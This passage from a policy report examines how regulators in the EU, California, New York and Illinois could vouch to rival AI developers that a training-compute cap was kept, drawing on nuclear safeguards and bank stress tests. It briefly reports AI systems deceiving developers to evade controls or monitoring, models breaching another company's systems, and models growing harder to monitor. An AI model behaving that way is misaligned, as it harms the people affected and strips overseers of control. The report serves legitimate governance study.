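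Pistillo goes further, with a reading of the Act under which a company places its model on the market once it builds the model into an internal tool and puts that tool into service. The Act exempts tools made solely for scientific research, but Pistillo thinks research aimed at new products would not qualify. This reading would cover many of the models that AI companies use to speed up their own work.

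Even so, this reading would not cover every secret run. It applies to models in use, so a model that a company had trained but was only testing would still fall outside the Act. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to "own use in the Union", and a company whose researchers used the model only in California could argue that the definition does not apply to it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

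Until it does, the absence of a notice is weak evidence that a developer has held back. The developer might have trained a large model for its own research, or trained one without yet deciding whether to offer it in Europe. The Commission could not rule out either possibility from its files.

### The AI Office's powers and their first uses

For the first year, the Commission could receive notices but could not punish developers for failing to send them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

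The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that inaccurate answers to a request can lead to fines, so reporting a false compute figure would be a considerable risk for a developer if officials had a realistic chance of detecting it.

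The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers when these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients but said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

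In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these requests is reported to have covered training compute, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model so far.

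These powers would not directly help developers enforce a promise to one another, because the Commission has them to enforce the Act, which sets no upper limit on training compute. If a company promised its rivals to stay within 10^27 FLOP but trained a model with 3×10^27, the Commission would learn from a correct notification that the company had broken its promise, but the rivals would not know. The extra compute alone would give the Commission no reason to fine the company.

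The Commission also does not routinely confirm the figures it receives. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organizations complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call for the capacity to verify claims about compute. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

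### The public list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list naming the general-purpose models with systemic risk. This list is the only part of the procedure meant for the public, and the Commission must still protect trade secrets and other confidential business information when publishing it.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. Its web page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to any list. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A complete public list would have partly answered that question.

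If the list did appear, a rival that found a model on it could infer that the model's training compute had passed or would pass 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission had designated the model for other reasons. The rival could not distinguish a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP from one trained with 2×10^27, although only the second would exceed a cap of 10^27. It would learn almost nothing from the list about models already on sale, since it can test their capabilities itself.

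If the Commission added each model to the list as soon as the developer gave notice of it, rivals might learn of a large run several weeks before it ended. But Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model, and a developer would probably object that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. If the Commission agreed, the list would leave out the runs that rivals most want to know about.

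A missing name would be even harder to interpret. The developer might have started no new run, persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk, kept the model out of Europe, or failed to report it. Further training of a listed model would not add a name either, because the Commission regards later versions as the same model.

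## What California and other states receive

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold that President Biden's order set for reports to the federal government. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses compute only to decide which developers have duties. It does not require them to state how much compute a model took in anything they publish or file.

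Each developer counts its own training compute. As in the FRONTIER Act, the total for a model includes later stages of training, so a model with 8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold even though no single run did. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

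SB 53 does not require companies to tell the state that they have crossed the threshold, or create a register of developers. Shortly after the act passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including ones from OpenAI and xAI. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still counts only a handful, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

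The legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, considering whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. It must also account for improvements in training methods. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of these methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, in less than three years developers could use 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model.

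### What developers must publish

California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the existing requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, uses, risks and incidents. The requirements call for two main public documents.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

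The other document is a transparency report, which any frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company owes the report only when it makes a model available to others, and giving the model to a third party mainly for development or testing doesn't count. A company therefore never has to publish a report on a model it keeps to itself.

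Developers may redact trade secrets from both documents. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not require them to send it to the state.

A company could write a compute cap into its framework, as it could under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about their compliance, and the attorney general can sue over a breach. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that can afford a run above 10^27 FLOP, and the attorney general would first have to find out about the run. The company could also remove the cap later, as it could under the federal bill.

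### What developers file in private

The confidential filings go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for reporting critical safety incidents and submitting summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, but it is not required to have one for the model's size.

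The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
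- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So OpenAI did not have to report even an incident that made headlines, let alone describe the internal prototype involved.

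The breach led to a push for stronger rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

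The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would widen incident reporting, require independent testing and verification at every stage, including training, and let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. These are only proposals, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Mandatory verification during training could put an independent verifier inside each company who knows how large its current run is, but the main recommendations do not include a duty to report compute.

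### Clues in the quarterly summaries

The state is more likely to learn about a new model from the summaries than from the other private filing. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The California act does not require the office to agree to that schedule.

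A company must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. A powerful new internal model should therefore lead to a new assessment, which the next summary should mention. Suppose a company reports in its March summary that its models need close supervision to complete a research project, and in its June summary that they can complete one alone. An official comparing the two might guess that the company has a new model. Since the duty covers only frontier models, the official could also infer that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP in total.

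The guess could easily be wrong, because the company might have given an old model better tools, trained it a little further or tested it more carefully. Even if there is a new model, the summary doesn't have to show whether training it took 2×10^26 or 2×10^27 FLOP.

The summary may also arrive late. If the 43-day run of 6×10^26 FLOP in the earlier example starts on 1 April, it ends in mid-May. If the company starts using the model widely in July and files at the end of each quarter, the state may first learn of the run at the end of September, more than four months after training finished. The European Commission should learn of a comparable run within two weeks of the developer's decision to go ahead, if the model is intended for the EU market. A company that trains a model but doesn't yet use it may have no assessment of internal use to summarize.

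SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Reason Foundation worries that companies will produce documents that satisfy the law without improving anyone's understanding. That seems a real danger, because the act requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries, and gives it no express power to demand the full assessments behind them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. So far, the law has not provided that verification for training compute. The summaries deal with how a company uses its models, so they might be better evidence for a different kind of commitment, such as a promise not to let AI systems run research without supervision.

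### The anonymized incident reports

SB 53 does have a regulator draw conclusions from secret filings and pass them on. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The act doesn't expressly require the office to publish the report, but reports to the legislature normally become public. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on what whistleblowers at the companies have disclosed.

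The anonymized report shows that a state can reveal something about confidential filings without releasing them. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs information about a particular company, which anonymizing removes. The report also covers only incidents, so it will not describe the quarterly summaries.

Anonymity may not work well with so few developers. If the report describes one serious incident and newspapers have already covered one, readers will match them up. A report of no incidents would be more useful to rivals, since it would mean the office had reviewed no qualifying report from any developer. Rivals would still have to trust that every company had filed what it should.

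### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. The texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Their main private and official filings compare with California's as follows:

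| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives incident and audit reports |
| Disclosure statement | None | From 2027, renewed every two years | From 2027, renewed every year |
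| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule with the agency's agreement |
| Audit report | None | None | Yearly from 2028, with redactions |
| Does any filing have to state training compute? | No | No | No |

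The disclosure statement is the main addition in both states. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Rivals will learn nothing new about OpenAI or Anthropic from the list, but they could learn that a company outside the leading group has started its first training run above 10^26 FLOP, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins such a run.

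Both laws also require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency that receives it. New York's office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use these powers to ask for training compute without a new law. If the form required the training compute of the company's largest model, a much larger run would arguably be a material change, and the company would have to file again. California's office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

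New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that trained a model elsewhere and used it only in California could therefore leave it out of its New York filings.

Illinois comes closest to providing outside proof. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's main safety requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must sign a certification of the results. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and to send the redacted copy to the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like the audits in the FRONTIER Act, these could show rivals whether a company had kept to any compute cap in its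 framework, but only once a year, and the assurance would come from the auditor rather than the state.

New York will start issuing its own anonymized incident reports in 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by January 2029. Both states' reports can also include any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, subject to limits like California's. The agencies could therefore include a general statement about training runs if they had the figures to support one.

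### What a state could say about the largest run today

The developer in the earlier example promised to stay within 10^27 FLOP, and its largest run used 6×10^26. A California official could point out that the company has published the documents required for a frontier model, which indicates that at least one of its models took more than 10^26 FLOP in total, but rivals can read those documents themselves. The official might also know from a quarterly summary that the company is using an unreleased model.

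The official could not say that the largest run used 6×10^26 FLOP, or that it stayed below 10^27, because a company that had used 3×10^27 could have filed the same kinds of documents. The official also could not rule out a larger run in progress, because SB 53 requires no filing when training begins. Officials in New York and Illinois know even less for now, since companies do not have to file disclosure statements there until January. If the developer volunteered its compute figure to any of the three states, officials would have no required filing to check it against.

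## What a regulator could certify without passing on the report

Suppose three frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, promise one another not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP between 1 January and 30 June. All three file compute reports with the same regulator, which keeps the reports secret. The regulator could tell Alder and Birch any of four things about Cedar, from weakest to strongest:

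1. Cedar has filed its report.
2. Cedar's report shows no run above 10^27 FLOP.
3. The regulator has checked and found no run above 10^27 FLOP at Cedar.
4. Cedar has kept its whole commitment.

No regulator appears to make statements of this kind to rival AI developers today. The lists of filers that New York and Illinois will publish from 2027 come close to the weakest such statement.

### From a filing to a kept promise

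An official can confirm that Cedar has filed a report by checking that it arrived. Cedar's rivals, Alder and Birch, would then know that Cedar is dealing with the regulator, but the report could still describe a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. How much the confirmation reveals depends on what Cedar had to file. Confirming a yearly statement of its name and owners reveals no secrets. But if the law requires a notice for each new model, and the regulator confirms that Cedar sent one in February, rivals would learn that a new model is coming. The regulator could instead confirm that Cedar has made every filing the law requires, but it would then have to know about any run that Cedar had failed to report.

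To confirm that Cedar's report shows no run above 10^27 FLOP, the regulator needs the planned total compute for every run in the report. Suppose Cedar breaks its promise on 1 February by starting a run of 2×10^27 FLOP. It uses 400,000 chips, twice as many as in the earlier example, so the run takes the same 72 days and ends on 14 April. Cedar has used 7.7×10^26 FLOP by the end of February and passes 10^27 on 9 March. An official who checked only the compute used so far would therefore give Cedar a favorable certificate at the end of February, four weeks after it broke its promise.

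Rivals learn from a favorable statement about the report that Cedar has either stayed within the cap, misled the government or left a run out. If the law punishes false filings, the statement is better evidence than a press release. A single answer reveals little because everyone already knew the cap, but rivals could learn more if they could ask about other sizes. If they knew that a run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, each further yes-or-no answer could halve that range on a logarithmic scale, so after three answers they would know the figure to within a factor of 10^(1/8), or about 1.33. That is roughly as precise as the estimate developers give the European Commission in confidence. The regulator should therefore answer only the question the developers agreed on in advance.

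To say that it has checked, the regulator also needs evidence from outside Cedar's report, such as electricity records or inspections, and it needs to know about any clusters that Cedar rents. Rivals then get some protection against a hidden run. But a statement that the regulator found no run doesn't prove there was none, and its value depends on how thoroughly the regulator searched. The regulator could make the statement more convincing by describing the search, but saying that inspectors had visited all five of Cedar's data centers and examined the logs of 400,000 chips would reveal the kind of information Cedar wanted to keep secret.

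To certify that Cedar has kept its whole commitment, the regulator would have to interpret the commitment as well as check compliance. For example, it would have to decide whether the cap applies to single runs or to a model's total compute, and whether it covers runs by subsidiaries and contractors. Rivals would learn the verdict and would have to trust the regulator's interpretation. If the commitment had several parts, an unfavorable verdict would reveal less about any one of them but cast suspicion on all of them. Until 30 June, the regulator could only certify that Cedar had kept its commitment so far.

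### When a yes turns into a no

Developers would want regular updates on a promise like this. If the regulator issued certificates at the end of each month, any 72-day run would span at least two of them, which would give rivals some time to respond. But even a series of yes-or-no answers reveals something about a company's plans.

Suppose Birch receives certificates for January, February and March, but not for April. Alder and Cedar will probably conclude that Birch started a run above the cap in April. If they believe that Birch has 400,000 chips running at 40% of peak, they can calculate that the run needs more than 36 days and cannot finish before about 7 May. Even if no certificate were missing, rivals would learn from a favorable one on 30 June that Birch had no run above the cap under way and so could not finish one until early August. They could time their own product launches accordingly.

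A single certificate on 30 June would reveal less, but it would come 11 weeks after Cedar's secret run had ended. Each developer mainly needs to know whether both of the others have complied, so a better compromise might be a joint certificate, issued monthly and covering all three. If the certificates stopped, an honest Alder would know that Birch or Cedar was responsible, but it would not know which, and an honest Birch could not show that it had complied.

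If a regulator certifies developers individually, refusing a certificate amounts to accusing the developer. Making certificates optional wouldn't help, because every developer that qualified would ask for one, and rivals would assume that any developer that didn't ask had failed to qualify.

Yet the regulator might refuse for an innocent reason. The EU's guidelines allow a 30% error, so if Birch reported 8.0×10^26 FLOP, a cautious official could not certify that it had stayed under the cap, even if it had. Rivals would then suspect Birch of cheating, and those who knew the official's rule could infer that its reported figure was close to the cap or above it.

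The regulator could use a third answer, "not yet determined", for such cases. A developer that was cheating would also prefer that answer to a no, so the regulator would need a deadline for deciding yes or no. The developers would have to agree on what happens in the meantime. If any missing certificate released the others from their promise, they could resume competing because of one late form.

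### The promise under three reporting schemes

Cedar's run of 2×10^27 FLOP, from 1 February to 14 April, can serve as a test of the filings that governments have required or proposed. The table assumes that Cedar breaks its promise to its rivals but obeys the law. For the United States, it uses the quarterly reports that BIS proposed under the now-revoked executive order.

| Scheme | Would the regulator hold the run's size? | Before or after the run ended? | Strongest statement the filings could support |
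| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoked US scheme | Only if officials asked for it in their follow-up questions | Probably before, if Cedar had planned the run by 15 January; otherwise after | The report shows no run above the cap, if officials had asked for sizes |
| EU notification | Yes, to within 30%, if Cedar intends to offer the model in the EU; probably not if it keeps the model to itself outside the EU | Before, by mid-February | The notices show no model above the cap |
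| California filings | No | After, if a summary of internal use hints at a new model | The developer has filed |

The European Commission would be in the best position. Even with a 30% error, a notified figure of 2.0×10^27 FLOP means at least 1.4×10^27, so about two months before the run ended, officials would know that Cedar was going to exceed the cap. They could also confirm that Alder's notified run of 6×10^26 FLOP was within it. But if Cedar trained the model for its own researchers in California, the Commission would probably receive no notice, and its files would look the same as if Cedar had kept its promise.

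Under the American proposal, the date of Cedar's first notice would have depended on when it planned the run. If Cedar had decided on the run on 20 January, the notice would have been due on 15 April, one day after training finished. If it had planned the run by 15 January, BIS would have learned that month that a run above 10^26 FLOP was coming. BIS could then have asked for the exact size and would probably have had the answer by March.

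California would never receive the size. If Cedar began using the model internally in May, a summary at the end of June might suggest that Cedar had something new.

A regulator could not state, from any of these filings alone, that it had checked what the developer reported. An official could compare a notice with other evidence, but would have to obtain that evidence separately.

### Promises that need other evidence

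A compute figure can help a regulator check a promise about the size of training runs, but not much else. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar also promise to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons before their own staff use it. Alder would report the same 6×10^26 FLOP whether it tested the model thoroughly, skipped the tests or ignored the results. To certify this promise, a regulator would need to know which tests Alder ran, what they found and when staff first used the model.

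Limits on internal use are just as hard to check. Suppose the three promise not to let their models do AI research without supervision. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If a model has 2 trillion parameters, 10,000 copies that each produce 100 tokens per second need about 4×10^18 FLOP per second. Even if chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, this would take 20,000 of them, a tenth of the 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. A company could therefore run thousands of copies as AI researchers without adding anything to its training total. The regulator would need usage logs and some way to tell supervised work from unsupervised work.

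A promise to protect model weights from theft requires a different kind of evidence again. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, draws on seven security regimes in American industries to design options for AI. The strictest version relies on audits, in-person inspections and government staff who try to break into the company's systems. In a voluntary version, an industry body would list certified developers in a public registry and disclose noncompliance. Rivals could use the registry much like a compliance certificate. But Mitch and colleagues rate the likelihood of compliance with this version as only medium-low, because developers would have little reason to join beyond protecting their reputations.

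### Telling rivals about risks instead of compute

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety information to governments and partly to one another. Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, worked on it at Google DeepMind. The proposal divides the information by who should receive it:

- Only governments would receive details of how companies build and use their models. These include the compute for current and upcoming training runs and, for cybersecurity purposes, lists of hardware and the locations of data centers.
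- Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms. This covers the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses.
- The same three groups would learn how developers reduce those risks, for example through safeguards against misuse, security standards and staff screening.

Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and it is meant to stop companies from benefiting without taking part.

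If Cedar joined such a system and promised to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, Alder and Birch could read the results themselves without a regulator's summary, though they would still have to trust that Cedar had reported honestly. The proposal would not help them check compliance with the compute cap, because a report on a safety incident would omit the model's compute, design and data. A compliance certificate could fill this gap by giving rivals one conclusion drawn from information that only the government holds.

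Kolt and colleagues expect some developers to hesitate to take part without assurances that their competitors will too. Developers face the same problem, on a larger scale, in deciding whether to slow down. One solution the paper offers is a bond, which each developer pays before joining and gets back in stages as long as it participates in good faith. Alder, Birch and Cedar could adapt this idea by each depositing a large sum and recovering a sixth of it with every monthly certificate. Unlike the original bond, which would reward honest reporting, this one would reward restraint. It would also make the regulator's mistakes expensive.

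Removing names from damaging reports before rivals see them, as Kolt and colleagues also suggest, would not work for a shared commitment, because Alder needs to know that Birch and Cedar in particular have complied. Safety information is also hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions reduces risk but also improves the product, so its inventor may want only the government to see it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results might also discourage some companies from testing rigorously.

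### How nuclear inspectors announce their conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, regularly draws public conclusions from data it must keep confidential, including commercial and industrial secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes the IAEA's duty of confidentiality into account when companies ask for protection of sensitive information.

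The wording of the IAEA's annual conclusions depends on how much it could verify. In 2024 it applied safeguards, its system of checks, in 190 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Eight states with narrower agreements received narrower conclusions, and the remaining 15 received none.

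To extend its conclusion from "declared" nuclear material to "all" nuclear material, the IAEA needs an additional protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Even then, 61 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol were still waiting for the broader conclusion. This step resembles going from checking the runs in a developer's report to looking for hidden ones, so an AI regulator could probably vouch for reported runs long before it could rule out unreported ones.

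The IAEA's conclusions are credible partly because its own staff do the checking. They carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. The agency also refuses to draw a conclusion about a state when its access is too poor. The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material, but the IAEA decided it could no longer vouch for them because they still use an outdated agreement that limits inspections.

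The IAEA will also withhold assurance from a state it suspects. In 2025 its head said the agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve outstanding questions. This was widely understood as a serious charge. The dispute later escalated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The agency handled Ukraine differently. It could not draw the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some of the material. But the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern. An AI regulator could use similar wording for Birch if an imprecise estimate forced it to refuse a certificate. Rivals would then know that the regulator lacked proof of compliance but had no sign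 of cheating.

Inspectors can return to a store of uranium and measure it again, but once a training run is over, the chips are free for other work, and the main evidence is the model and the records, both of which the developer controls. The IAEA's timetable would also be far too slow. Its board discussed the conclusions for 2025 in June 2026, about 14 months after a 72-day run that began in February 2025 would have ended. And AI regulators have no comparable corps of inspectors for data centers.

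The IAEA also sends its member states more detailed confidential reports, which don't always stay confidential. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) quotes one that the Associated Press had seen. If a regulator gave Alder and Birch a detailed explanation of its findings about Cedar, it should expect others to read it eventually, which is a good reason to keep the certificate short.

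### What made bank stress tests believable

In 2009, during the financial crisis, US authorities ran a stress test on the 19 largest banks, estimating how much each would lose in a severe recession. They published the results even though some people at the Federal Reserve feared that this would harm the weaker banks. There was also a traditional view that banks cooperate more readily when they know regulators' findings will stay confidential, according to International Business Times' *Bernanke*.

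Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later called the test one of the turning points of the crisis. He was praising his own program, but the reasons he gave are plausible. The regulators published estimated losses for each bank and each type of exposure, so investors could see more than which banks had passed. They also found that ten of the 19 banks needed to raise a total of $75 billion, which made the other nine banks' passes more credible.

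In 2009 regulators had to start from the banks' own estimates, which they questioned and adjusted. Bernanke (2013) explained in *Stress Testing Banks* that by 2013 the Fed had detailed data on more than 350 million consumer loans and over 40 models for estimating losses and revenues. Experts who did not work on the tests reviewed the models, and a council of outsiders gave independent advice. The Fed still runs its own models on data the banks supply. In 2026 all 32 banks it tested stayed above the required minimum (Federal Reserve 2026).

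The European Union's bank stress tests show the risk of having the publisher do less of the checking. The banks calculate their own results, using a common method and scenario. The European Banking Authority publishes them but has left most of the checking to the European Central Bank and national supervisors. *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) found that in the 2018 test the Authority had not used its powers to request special reviews or join on-site inspections. The Authority published an unprecedented amount of data, but not how many banks would have fallen below their capital requirements, so investors had no clear verdict. A compliance certificate would give rival developers a verdict but none of the figures behind it.

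Rivals might mistake a certificate for a forecast. In the EU's 2011 bank stress test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily in July, but it was in serious trouble by October. The European Commission replied that economic conditions had changed since the test, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). That may be true, but people had taken the result as a judgment about the bank's future. A certificate for February would likewise give Alder no information about what Cedar does in March.

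Eight smaller banks failed the same test. Their national supervisors publicly argued that the banks would have passed if the test had counted certain other capital measures, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). Cedar would probably dispute the counting rules in the same way if a regulator refused it a certificate, so the developers should settle those rules before anyone has a result to defend.

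The comparison with banks fails in an important respect, because American regulators made their verdicts convincing by publishing detailed figures, which a compliance certificate is supposed to avoid. Investors could compare the estimated losses with what they already knew about each bank. If Alder learned only that Cedar had complied, it could not make such a comparison and would have to rely much more on the regulator's reputation, which a new AI office would not yet have. Banks also benefit when investors learn that other banks are sound, because a panic can spread between them. AI developers gain less than banks do from their rivals' good reputations, and more from learning their rivals' plans.

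An AI regulator would also have to decide how much to reveal about its methods. In 2013 the Fed kept the full details of its stress-test models secret, and bankers complained that the models were a "black box". Bernanke worried that if banks knew the models, they would copy them to make passing easier and stop thinking for themselves about risk. The Fed has since become more open, and in October 2025 it asked for public comment on the models. If an AI regulator explained exactly how it searched for hidden training runs, Alder and Birch would have more reason to believe its certificates, but Cedar would also learn where the regulator wasn't looking.

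## Whether the regulator knows enough to vouch for a developer

The developer that files a compute report supplies almost everything in it. So before a regulator tells Alder and Birch that Cedar has stayed within 10^27 FLOP, its staff need to know how Cedar's figure could be wrong and whether they would notice the error.

### How a reported figure can mislead

The simplest way to mislead a regulator is to leave out a training run. Cedar could accurately report one run of 5×10^26 FLOP and omit another of 2×10^27. Officials could check every number in the report and find no errors.

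Cedar could also split the secret run among several cloud providers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that a developer could stay below a reporting threshold by training a model partly with one provider and then continuing with another. If Cedar divided 2×10^27 FLOP evenly among three providers, each would see about 6.7×10^26, which is within the cap. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has used. A customer with 100,000 chips stands out even if it leaves before passing any threshold.

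The EU and California both add up all of a model's training compute, so splitting the work does not lower the total that Cedar should calculate. It only makes a false total harder to detect. But if the developers' promise covers only single runs, Cedar could split the work openly without breaking the promise.

Honest developers can also disagree about what to count, especially in reinforcement learning. A model typically produces many attempted solutions to a problem, and the developer may train it on only the best ones. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose Cedar has a model with 2 trillion parameters, which writes 100 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and Cedar trains it on the best 10 trillion:

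| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 50 trillion tokens | 6 × (2×10^12) × (5×10^13) | 6.0×10^26 |
| Training on the best solutions | 6 × (2×10^12) × 10^13 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Writing all the solutions | 2 × (2×10^12) × 10^14 | 4.0×10^26 |

If Cedar counts only the work that directly changes the model's weights, its total is 7.2×10^26 FLOP, well within the cap. Counting the writing as well raises the total to 1.12×10^27 FLOP, which means Cedar has broken its promise.

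In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) applies the narrower method to ordinary general-purpose models and the broader one when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. Even under the broader method, Cedar could argue that much of its discarded work was a failed experiment, which need not count. It could also remove the 4.0×10^26 from its total by publishing the solutions, if the exemption for public synthetic data is read literally.

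A company could also underreport through a simple mistake. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but chips usually work faster at lower precision. A company that used a chip's 16-bit peak speed to calculate the compute for a run that mostly used 8-bit arithmetic could report about half the true figure.

If Cedar trained abroad, its total should again stay the same, but the evidence would be beyond the regulator's reach. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that developers could rent data centers in other jurisdictions to get around checks based on chip location. Better methods of distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, would make this easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that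 clusters of around 5,000 chips could together do a large training run. Forty such clusters would match the 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples. If Cedar rented four in each of ten countries, no single government would see more than a tenth of the work.

### What a regulator needs besides the report

The most detailed study of how to check such reports is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND. It deals mainly with countries that check on each other, but its framework also fits a regulator and a company. Applied to Cedar, it means that officials would have to establish four things:

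- Cedar did the training it declared, in the way it declared.
- That training was within the cap.
- Cedar's known clusters did no other large training.
- Cedar had no large clusters that it had failed to declare.

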